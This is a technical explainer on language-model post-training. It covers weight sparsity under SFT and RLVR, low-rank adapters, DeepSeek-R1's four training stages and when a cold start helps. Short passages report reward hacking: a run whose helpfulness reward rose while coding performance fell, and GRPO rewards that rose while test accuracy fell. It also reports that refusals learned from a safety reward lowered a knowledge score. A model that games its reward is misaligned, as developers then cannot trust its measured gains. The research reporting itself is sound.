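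At the lower learning rate, 85.3 to 89.6 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with 51.9 to 60.0 per cent at the higher rate. In matched comparisons, on-policy data never produced sparser updates than off-policy data. Forgetting was also greater at the higher rate. Average scores on seven tests unrelated to the training task changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. When Piskorz and colleagues tried further rates on Countdown, sparsity and scores on the unrelated tests both fell steadily as the rate rose.

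High accuracy on the training tasks did not require a high rate. The best average was 72 per cent with on-policy data and 73 per cent with off-policy data. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71 to 73 per cent in every setting, while reverse KL gave 35 to 72 per cent.

The gradients explain this difference. Suppose there are only two tokens, the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, and the student gives one of them only 0.001. Forward KL pushes that token's logit up by the difference in probabilities, 0.499. Reverse KL multiplies its push by the student's probability, which brings it to about 0.007. A student trained with reverse KL therefore learns very slowly to use tokens it almost never produces, and it does better on responses it wrote itself.

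On-policy data helped in some ways. Students trained on three-number Countdown puzzles did 10 to 15 per cent better on a harder four-number version if they had learned from their own responses. When a teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish, the students usually started doing so too, but those trained on their own responses with reverse KL mostly continued to reason in English.

The advantage on harder puzzles did not reliably last through further training. Piskorz and colleagues gave the Countdown students 300 steps of RLVR on four-number puzzles. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower rate improved quickly and then collapsed. The students that finished with the highest training rewards had started near zero. They had learned from the teacher's responses, with forward KL at the lower rate or reverse KL at the higher one.

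The findings about sparsity and forgetting held for a second family of models, without gradient clipping, and on mathematics problems with answers of about 600 tokens. On those problems, on-policy data with reverse KL gave the best accuracy, but there was only one run per setting. No student had more than 1.5 billion weights, and no reasoning trace was longer than about 2,000 tokens. The results count against on-policy data as the cause of sparse updates. Because both arms of the experiment used a teacher and no reward, the results do not test whether learning from a reward has an effect of its own.

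Miahi and Belilovsky found something similar in actual RLVR. Even when they trained on responses up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5 per cent of the bf16 values stayed the same at each step.

### What remains of the difference

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT, on-policy distillation and RLVR in a model with 8 billion weights. The distillation and RLVR runs started from the same SFT model and used the same mathematics problems.

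| Training | Learning rate | Steps | Weights unchanged | Rotation of the strongest directions in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.00001, falling to 0.000001 | about 5,400 | 8.1% | above 10° |
| On-policy distillation | 0.000001 | about 300 | 51.6% | about 1° |
| RLVR | 0.000001 | about 1,000 | 77.2% | below 0.5° |

SFT used a learning rate up to ten times as high and ran for many more steps, so its row is weak evidence about the method. In the other two rows, which share a learning rate, distillation changed about twice as many weights as RLVR in less than a third of the steps. Their batch sizes differed, but both methods trained on the model's own responses, so on-policy data can't explain the gap. The training signal differed most, since a teacher gives separate feedback on every token, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Shen and colleagues found that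 switching distillation to off-policy responses barely altered the course of the weight changes, but mixing in enough of the RLVR reward did alter it.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones, and its results suggest why the training signal matters. In SFT, the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was −0.007, so each new gradient was almost unrelated to the earlier ones.

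Rounding magnifies that difference. If every step goes the same way, the rounded value of a weight near 0.01 changes after about 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. If the steps go up and down at random, the distance covered grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the same change takes roughly 900. Real gradients fall between these extremes, but this effect may explain why RLVR leaves more weights unchanged even at the same learning rate, and why two RL runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

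The method may also affect which weights change by limiting the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, the median rate of the SFT models in the table above. Developers who choose reinforcement learning therefore tend to use small steps, which leave most stored values unchanged.

The published SFT models changed far more of their weights than the published RL models, but much of that difference probably comes from learning rates and the length of training. The rest seems to come from the noisier signal in reinforcement learning, and little of it from on-policy data. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would run SFT and RLVR from the same starting model with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Individual exceptions are also a reason not to treat sparsity as a signature of the method. Wu and colleagues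 list an SFT model that left 60.4 per cent of its weights unchanged and an RL model that left only 46.5 per cent unchanged.

The number of changed weights also doesn't indicate how much a model has learned. *Do We Need Adam?* replaced the usual optimiser in RLVR with plain gradient descent, which needs a much higher learning rate but doesn't rescale the step for each weight. The share of unchanged weights rose from between 87 and 92 per cent to more than 99.8 per cent. For a model with 8 billion weights, average accuracy was 55.8 per cent with gradient descent and 55.6 per cent with the usual optimiser when responses could run to about 3,000 tokens. When they could run to about 8,000, it was 70.0 per cent with gradient descent and 69.5 per cent with the usual optimiser.

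### What low-rank adapters show

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, can also show how large a change reinforcement learning needs. It freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. Their width sets the rank of the change. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192.

According to Zhu and colleagues, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that even rank-1 adapters could match full training in reinforcement learning. One reason may be that a reward carries very little information. *Do We Need Adam?* cites the same report's estimate that a response in reinforcement learning supplies a roughly fixed number of bits regardless of length, while in SFT the information grows with the number of tokens.

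An adapter changes the weights in almost the opposite way from the full training that Mukherjee and colleagues studied. Multiplying its two thin matrices gives a change of very low rank, which usually alters every entry of the large matrix slightly before rounding. Full training changes few stored values, but the change has nearly full rank. If both methods reach the same accuracy, the gain depends on neither the small number of changed values nor the high rank. The high rank also seems to result largely from the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, the effective rank of the RLVR change was about 25 per cent of the maximum, compared with about 88 per cent under AdamW, the standard version of Adam.

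Shen and colleagues found that on-policy distillation can also work with weight updates limited to a few directions. About a fifth of the way through training, they identified the 16 strongest directions in each matrix's change so far and restricted all later updates to those directions. Distillation performed as well as it did without the restriction, while SFT got worse.

Which directions an adapter trains can matter more than how many it trains. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts its adapters from the strongest patterns in each matrix, and Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab had suggested that it might improve on ordinary adapters. Zhu and colleagues tested both in RLVR at ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and at three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear gain in any of these settings. At the higher learning rates, which adapters often need to match full training, PiSSA frequently collapsed, while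 ordinary LoRA was more stable.

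## What did each training stage add in DeepSeek-R1?

To find out what a training stage adds to a model's abilities, researchers have to test the model before and after it. DeepSeek published such test scores for three intermediate models and the finished R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). All four models came from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

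### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

Before R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using RLVR without SFT. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and the model earned rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each on 32 questions.

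R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. An earlier version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave the final figure as 71.0. Most of the improvement was on hard problems. MATH is a set of competition problems graded 1 to 5 by difficulty. Accuracy on its hardest grade rose from about 55 to 90 per cent, while accuracy on the three easiest grades soon levelled off at 90 to 95.

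The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, perhaps partly because the responses were longer. Guo and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation, but a change in the training settings may also have contributed. At step 8,200 they raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. "Wait", which had been rare, also became much more common around then.

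*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies another possible cause of the growth, a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect responses progressively longer. The usual formula averages the loss over a response's tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token in a short one.

R1-Zero had no demonstrations in post-training, but its base model had been pretrained on a great deal of worked reasoning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the pretraining text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1, whose pretraining could not have included o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of RLVR, it scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per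 cent for the standard instruction-tuned version. RLVR can evidently produce a gain without o1's reasoning in the pretraining text, though this gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought. Its closing summary gave only the final answer. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, it scored 46.6 per cent, compared with 58.6 for the base model. Training on reasoning alone seems to have made the model worse at following instructions.

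### Four stages and three starts from the base model

DeepSeek made R1 in four stages and called the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

1. SFT on a few thousand long chains of thought turned the base model into Dev1. This was the cold start.
2. RLVR on reasoning tasks turned Dev1 into Dev2.
3. SFT on about 800,000 samples, many of them written by Dev2, turned the base model into Dev3.
4. Reinforcement learning with checked answers and, near the end, preference rewards turned Dev3 into R1.

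The third stage started again from the base model instead of continuing from Dev2. DeepSeek therefore carried over none of the weight changes from the first two stages, only text that Dev2 had generated. It didn't reuse R1-Zero's weights either, only its responses, which it used to make the cold-start examples.

The scores below are percentages, except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating. AIME and CNMO (the Chinese high-school olympiad) test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use competitive programming problems, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several languages. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model compares responses to open-ended requests.

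| Test | R1-Zero (RLVR only) | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (SFT on 800,000 samples) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
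| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

### The cold start

To make the cold-start examples, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero responses to each of thousands of problems and kept those that were readable and had the correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as mainly commercial, since users prefer first-person reasoning that reads like human thought. It also warns that users may trust the model more than they should because of this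 style.

The cold start that produced Dev1 raised the AIME score by about 43 points from the base model's 15.6 per cent, more than two-thirds of what R1-Zero gained from 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Much of Dev1's gain still depended on reinforcement learning, which had produced the solutions that Dev1 learned to imitate. Guo and colleagues describe Dev1's reasoning as partly degraded compared with R1-Zero's, and attribute this to the small number of examples. Dev1 did score 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but it was trained directly from the base model, so it had not lost any of R1-Zero's abilities.

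Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on competitive programming, solving 23.2 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench against 17.1 per cent. The more than 7,600 programming problems the company collected while preparing the cold-start data may have helped. Dev1's largest gains over R1-Zero were in following instructions and open-ended chat, where it scored 23 to 25 points higher on all three tests.

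### Reasoning RL and the language reward

DeepSeek then trained Dev1 in much the same way as R1-Zero, but added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language, so a chain with 90 English words out of 100 would earn 0.9 on an English question. Guo and colleagues also set the clipping parameter ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in the earlier example. A token's probability could therefore rise to 11 times its previous value before clipping removed the gradient. They found that a lower ε removed the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable.

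The RLVR stage between Dev1 and Dev2 mainly improved the kinds of tasks it rewarded. Dev2 scored 15 points higher than Dev1 on AIME and 16 points higher on CNMO, and its Codeforces rating rose by 153. Instruction following hardly changed. On the two chat tests, the AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points and the Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8.

Dev2 still did worse than R1-Zero on AIME, CNMO and GPQA Diamond, and even the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the last two. The readable style may have lowered these scores, but the two runs also differed in their rewards, and R1-Zero's last 2,200 steps allowed responses twice as long as this stage did. DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a small distilled model with 7 billion weights. The reward kept the model to one language, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were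 about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. The language reward alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 9-point gap on CNMO between R1-Zero and R1.

### SFT on 800,000 samples

For the third stage, DeepSeek drew several responses to each problem from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones, a method called *rejection sampling*. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare it with a reference answer. The company also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

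The full set had 804,745 samples:

| Subject | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The general samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some came from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The full set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained the base model on it for two to three epochs (full passes).

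Dev3 matched or slightly exceeded Dev2 on most of the reasoning tests, although it had no reinforcement learning of its own. Its AIME score was 4 points higher, or just over one of the 2024 contest's 30 problems. SFT on selected outputs had carried the gains from RLVR into a fresh copy of the base model. The Aider-Polyglot score rose most, from 25.6 to 44.8 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute this rise and the improvement on AlpacaEval to the general and software-engineering data.

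### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers, format and consistent language. It added general requests and preference rewards for the final 400.

Two reward models supplied the preference rewards. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and the safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the summary at the end of a response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the chain of thought as well.

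Open-ended chat improved far more in this stage than in any earlier one. AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7. The preference rewards are the most likely cause, because RLVR in the second stage had done little for either chat test. However, DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to have DeepSeek-V3 judge the training pairs. R1 was therefore trained to satisfy a judge with instructions similar to the benchmark's, so the gain on Arena-Hard may overstate how much more people would like its responses.

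Guo and colleagues call the gains in mathematics and code at this stage marginal, yet the Codeforces rating rose by 283, the largest rise of any stage. Much of that rise may have come from the 1,300 steps before preference rewards were added. Nobody can confirm this from the published scores, because DeepSeek did not report any for the model at that point. The rating is also a rough measure, based on problems from ten contests.

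DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because of *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. Guo and colleagues concluded that more steps with the preference reward might cause reward hacking. They consider reward hacking an unsolved problem for tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the result.

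R1 also scored lower than Dev3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, with 63.7 per cent against 66.9. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the low score mainly to refusals after training with the safety reward, and estimates that R1 would have exceeded 70 per cent without them. Even after the complete pipeline, R1 scored 83.3 per cent on IF-Eval, below the 86.1 of DeepSeek-V3, which had ordinary post-training, though V3 scored only 39.2 per cent on AIME.

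### Small models trained on R1's responses

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. It called this distillation, but it was plain SFT on text, whereas Piskorz and colleagues matched token probabilities in their experiments. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the small models afterwards.

For comparison, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, with RLVR alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. The models in the first two rows below were trained from that base model, and the one in the third row was trained from a much smaller model already specialised in mathematics.

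| Model and training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, RLVR alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT on the R1 samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT on the R1 samples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |

The model trained by imitation scored 25.6 points higher on AIME than the one trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. Even the 7-billion-weight model trained by imitation beat the larger RLVR model on both mathematics tests. In DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning on small models, those with 7 and 16 billion weights showed no meaningful gain on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Reinforcement learning later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which suggests that size was not the only obstacle and that pretraining on mathematics may help.

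This comparison doesn't show that SFT is better than RLVR in general, because the distilled models learned from solutions by a much stronger model. That model was about 20 times the size of the largest distilled Qwen model and had needed reinforcement learning to find those solutions. A developer with no stronger model to copy can't do this. The two methods can also be combined, and an early version of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions significant further gains from reinforcement learning on the distilled models, without giving figures.

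### The limits of a single pipeline

DeepSeek argues that R1 needed both SFT and reinforcement learning because SFT can teach tasks that have no reliable reward, and reinforcement learning can discover reasoning that nobody has demonstrated. The scores are consistent with this, but DeepSeek did not train a version of R1 with a stage removed or the stages reordered. It is therefore unknown whether R1 would have been worse if R1-Zero had supplied the third-stage samples, with no cold start. The amount of data also varied, from a few thousand examples in the first stage to 800,000 in the third, so the table is not a ranking of the methods.

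Other researchers would find it hard to fill these gaps by repeating the work. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a response to the article in *Nature*, criticizes the article for describing its training data unclearly and for being hard to reproduce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3 nevertheless went through a similar sequence of a cold start, reasoning RL, a stage that fused reasoning with other abilities, and general RL. The sequence has therefore been shown to work, though it may not be the best one.

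R1, released in January 2025, could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. R1 scored 49.2 per cent on a test of repairing real software, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Its training stages therefore provide little evidence about the long tasks with tools that developers now train models to do.

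## When is a cold start needed, and what makes a good one?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a cold start and R1 with one, so RLVR can begin from either kind of model. Whether it gets anywhere depends mostly on how often the starting model already solves the training problems, since a group of responses that all fail gives GRPO no signal. When a single response is right with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* responses contains at least one success is

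$$1-(1-p)^G$$

| Chance that one response is right | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 97% | over 99.9% |

In a batch of 256 questions with 16 responses each, a success rate of 1 per cent gives about 38 questions with a usable signal, and a rate of 0.1 per cent gives about 4. Training at 1 per cent is slow but can speed up, because each success that RLVR reinforces makes further successes more likely. At rates far below 0.1 per cent, the model may never start to improve.

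These figures assume that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves 5 per cent of the questions 20 per cent of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 1 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of groups contain a success. With RLVR, the model would improve quickly on the questions it sometimes solves, but it could progress on the others only if something it learned carried over to them.

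Larger groups help but take more compute to sample. In *Each Prompt Matters*, the Shopee LLM Team (2025) trained a reasoning model on the scale of a hundred billion weights, and reduced the share of groups with identical rewards by 17 per cent by sampling more responses per question. A cold start instead raises *p*, and in the table, raising *p* from 1 to 20 per cent helps far more than quadrupling the group size.

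### Where RL stalled and where it worked

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-o1*, met the problem in biology. Each of their puzzles lists the most active genes in 8 to 15 cells from one donor and a shuffled list of cell types, and the model must match each cell to its type. The reward was 1 if all the matches were right, 0 if any was wrong, and −1 if the response broke the required format. Random matching of eight cells succeeds once in 40,320 tries. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the same size as Cell-o1 but not tuned for this task, labelled 13.5 per cent of cells correctly but solved none of the 1,095 test puzzles. When Fang and colleagues ran GRPO without SFT, the model failed to learn from the reward and its responses grew much longer.

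For the cold start, Fang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write eight solutions to each of 10,155 puzzles and kept 3,912 that were correct and well formed. After SFT on these and then GRPO, the model solved 32.9 per cent of the test puzzles, while o1 solved 19.0 per cent. The all-or-nothing reward must have contributed to the stall in RL without a cold start. Fang and colleagues also tried a reward that gave credit for individual cells, but only with SFT. Partial credit might have been enough to get RL started without a cold start.

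RL without SFT worked for R1-Zero and for DeepSeek's small Qwen2-Math model. Three other groups have compared it directly with a cold start followed by RL. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on visual mathematics. *Reasoning Curriculum* covered six fields, including mathematics, code and logic. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two approaches on logic puzzles. The scores are average percentages.

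| Study | Starting model | RL alone | Cold start, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, He and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.0 | 55.9 |
| *Reasoning Curriculum* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 | 47.0 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8 | 13.1 |
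| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0 | 49.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 |

In visual mathematics, the benefit of a cold start shrank as the starting model got better, and the strongest model gained nothing. On the logic puzzles, the larger models gained most, and without SFT they did badly despite their size. The need for a cold start therefore seems to depend on how well a model does the particular task, not on its size. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues similarly call SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or can't produce enough successful samples.

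The comparisons are not quite fair to RL alone. The cold-start runs also had extra training and solutions from another model, often a stronger one, so their gains don't come only from having more groups that contain a success.

### What the examples teach

A cold start teaches a model, among other things, to put its final answer where the checker can find it. A response with the answer in the wrong place scores zero even if the reasoning is sound. *Reasoning Curriculum* started its Llama runs from the instruction-tuned version because the base model did not follow instructions reliably enough for the checker to extract its answers.

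Models also have to learn to end their responses. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B, an open base model, on long chains of thought and let it write up to 30,000 tokens per question. The model finished 24 per cent of its responses within that limit after one pass through a large set of examples, and 89 per cent after 32 passes through a smaller set. Its accuracy rose along with this share.

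*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports that most studies find longer example chains teach more than short ones. It also cites evidence that accuracy falls once chains pass a certain length, and that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases as the model improves.

Examples can also teach habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a mistake. *Reasoning Curriculum* used GPT-4o-mini to count these habits in models trained in three ways: RL on all six fields, a cold start followed by the same RL, and a cold start followed by RL on mathematics and then on all six fields. In some fields, the models without the separate mathematics stage checked or backtracked about as often as those with it, yet their average scores were about 4 points lower. SFT evidently teaches a model to write phrases that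 signal checking faster than it teaches the model to check well.

#### Does the reasoning have to be right?

Kopiczko and colleagues separated the form of the reasoning from its correctness. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, sorted its chains of thought by whether the final answer was right, and trained a copy of Olmo3-7B on each group for the same number of steps. After 16 passes over the data, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 37.3 per cent for the model trained on correct ones. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the scores were 29.3 and 23.4 per cent. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained on wrong solutions scored slightly lower, with 33.3 per cent against 34.2.

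A chain with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the problems Qwen3-8B failed were probably harder. The experiment shows that a correct final answer, the usual filter for cold-start data, is a poor guide to how useful a chain is for training, though it doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant. In another comparison, the quality of the teacher mattered more. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, four times as many training steps raised the best average score from 26.1 to 35.5 per cent. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the best score fell from 21.6 to 20.8 per cent.

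### How few examples are enough?

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made very small datasets popular. Both groups trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights on at most about a thousand chosen examples, and the models solved about half or more of the 2024 AIME problems. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the pretrained model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

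Later work suggests that careful selection was only part of the story. Kopiczko and colleagues drew their examples at random and held the number of training steps at 51,200, with one example per step. They could then spend the steps on many examples seen once or on a few seen many times. These are average accuracies on the two AIME contests and GPQA:

| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
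|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repetition helped all three models, even though Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass. The gains stopped roughly when the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. After that, Olmo3-7B held steady, while the two Qwen models got worse. Kopiczko and colleagues present it as an open question why memorising a few hundred chains of thought should help with new problems.

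*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* also supports using small sets for SFT. In its mathematical model of training, SFT works best with a few challenging examples, and too many can weaken useful structure learned in pretraining. In the same model, reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks are not too hard.

Yu, He and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their vision-language models. They drew the SFT examples and the RL questions from the same collection. SFT did better than GRPO with 1,000 to 5,000 samples, and SFT on 2,000 samples matched or beat GRPO on 20,000. Between 10,000 and 20,000 samples, GRPO kept improving, while SFT levelled off or declined. However, each SFT sample included a full solution, written by a model with 7 or 32 billion weights and filtered for quality, while each RL sample was a question with a known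 answer. SFT could match GRPO with a tenth of the samples partly because it learned from a teacher model's solutions.

The same study shows how RL can go wrong with little data. When Yu, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 samples, the training reward kept rising, but accuracy on separate mathematics tests rose, levelled off and then fell. They call these rewards deceptive and attribute this to both overfitting and reward hacking. Overfitting seems the simpler explanation, since nine-tenths of the reward depended on matching a known answer and the model saw the same questions more than once. Runs that began with SFT had lower training rewards but higher test accuracy.

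### The best SFT score is often not the best start

Developers usually pick the SFT model with the highest test scores and run RL on it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice with hundreds of models and more than a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on varying amounts and kinds of reasoning data, trained the resulting models with GRPO, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics tests before and after GRPO.

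For the Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after RL. After SFT, a Llama model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5 per cent lower on one test than a model trained on repeated examples, but after RL it scored about 6 per cent higher. Training on the shortest examples raised scores quickly during SFT but led to clearly lower scores after RL than training on a random selection. Every kind of SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score before RL, but most kinds left it with a lower score after RL than if it had skipped SFT. The exceptions were training on the longest examples and on a mixture of the longest and shortest.

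#### Lost variety and overfitting

A model with a higher score can be a worse starting point for RLVR. Suppose one model always solves two of four problems and never solves the others, so its pass@1 is 50 per cent, while a second model solves each problem 30 per cent of the time. Every group of 16 responses from the first model is all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO no learning signal. With the second model, 99.7 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures, so RLVR could raise its success rate on all four problems towards 100 per cent.

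This is why pass@*k* at a large *k* should predict the result of RL better than pass@1 does. In the example, pass@64 is 50 per cent for the first model and nearly 100 for the second. Kang and colleagues tested two predictors, pass@64 and the loss on reasoning examples held out of SFT. A rise in held-out loss is the usual sign of overfitting. They fitted a straight line on half of the SFT models and used it to predict the other half's scores after RL. The table gives the share of the variation each measure explained.

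| What varied during SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.58 | not applicable | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.73 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare different datasets, because each would need its own held-out examples. The Mistral figures in the second row come from only ten models and vary widely with the split. Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times for each SFT recipe and reported the best result, so the scores reflect what a recipe can reach rather than what a single run would give.

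Overfitting explains the problem with repetition. As the number of passes grew, SFT scores kept improving, but the held-out loss eventually rose sharply, and models with a high loss gained less from RL. Mistral's SFT scores rose for up to four passes, but its scores after RL stopped improving at two. The 16 or 32 passes that worked well for Kopiczko and colleagues may therefore not be a good preparation for RL, since those accuracies were measured straight after SFT. Some repetition still helps. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

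#### Distance from the model's own reasoning

Zhang and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the SFT loss function. They compared 19 models on logic puzzles and again found that their ranking changed a lot after identical RL. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss function with the best SFT score led to the worst score after RL. Pass@*k* at large *k* did not always rank these models correctly either, so it seems more useful for choosing data than for choosing loss functions.

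Their explanation is that SFT data come from another model, whereas in RL a model learns from its own responses. Suppose a teacher often writes step A and then finishes with steps B and C, which the student would almost never write. SFT makes the student more likely to write A, but in RL the student writes A and then wanders off, because it can't complete the path. Their method, PEAR, therefore gives each token a weight that depends on how plausible the student finds the rest of the solution:

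$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

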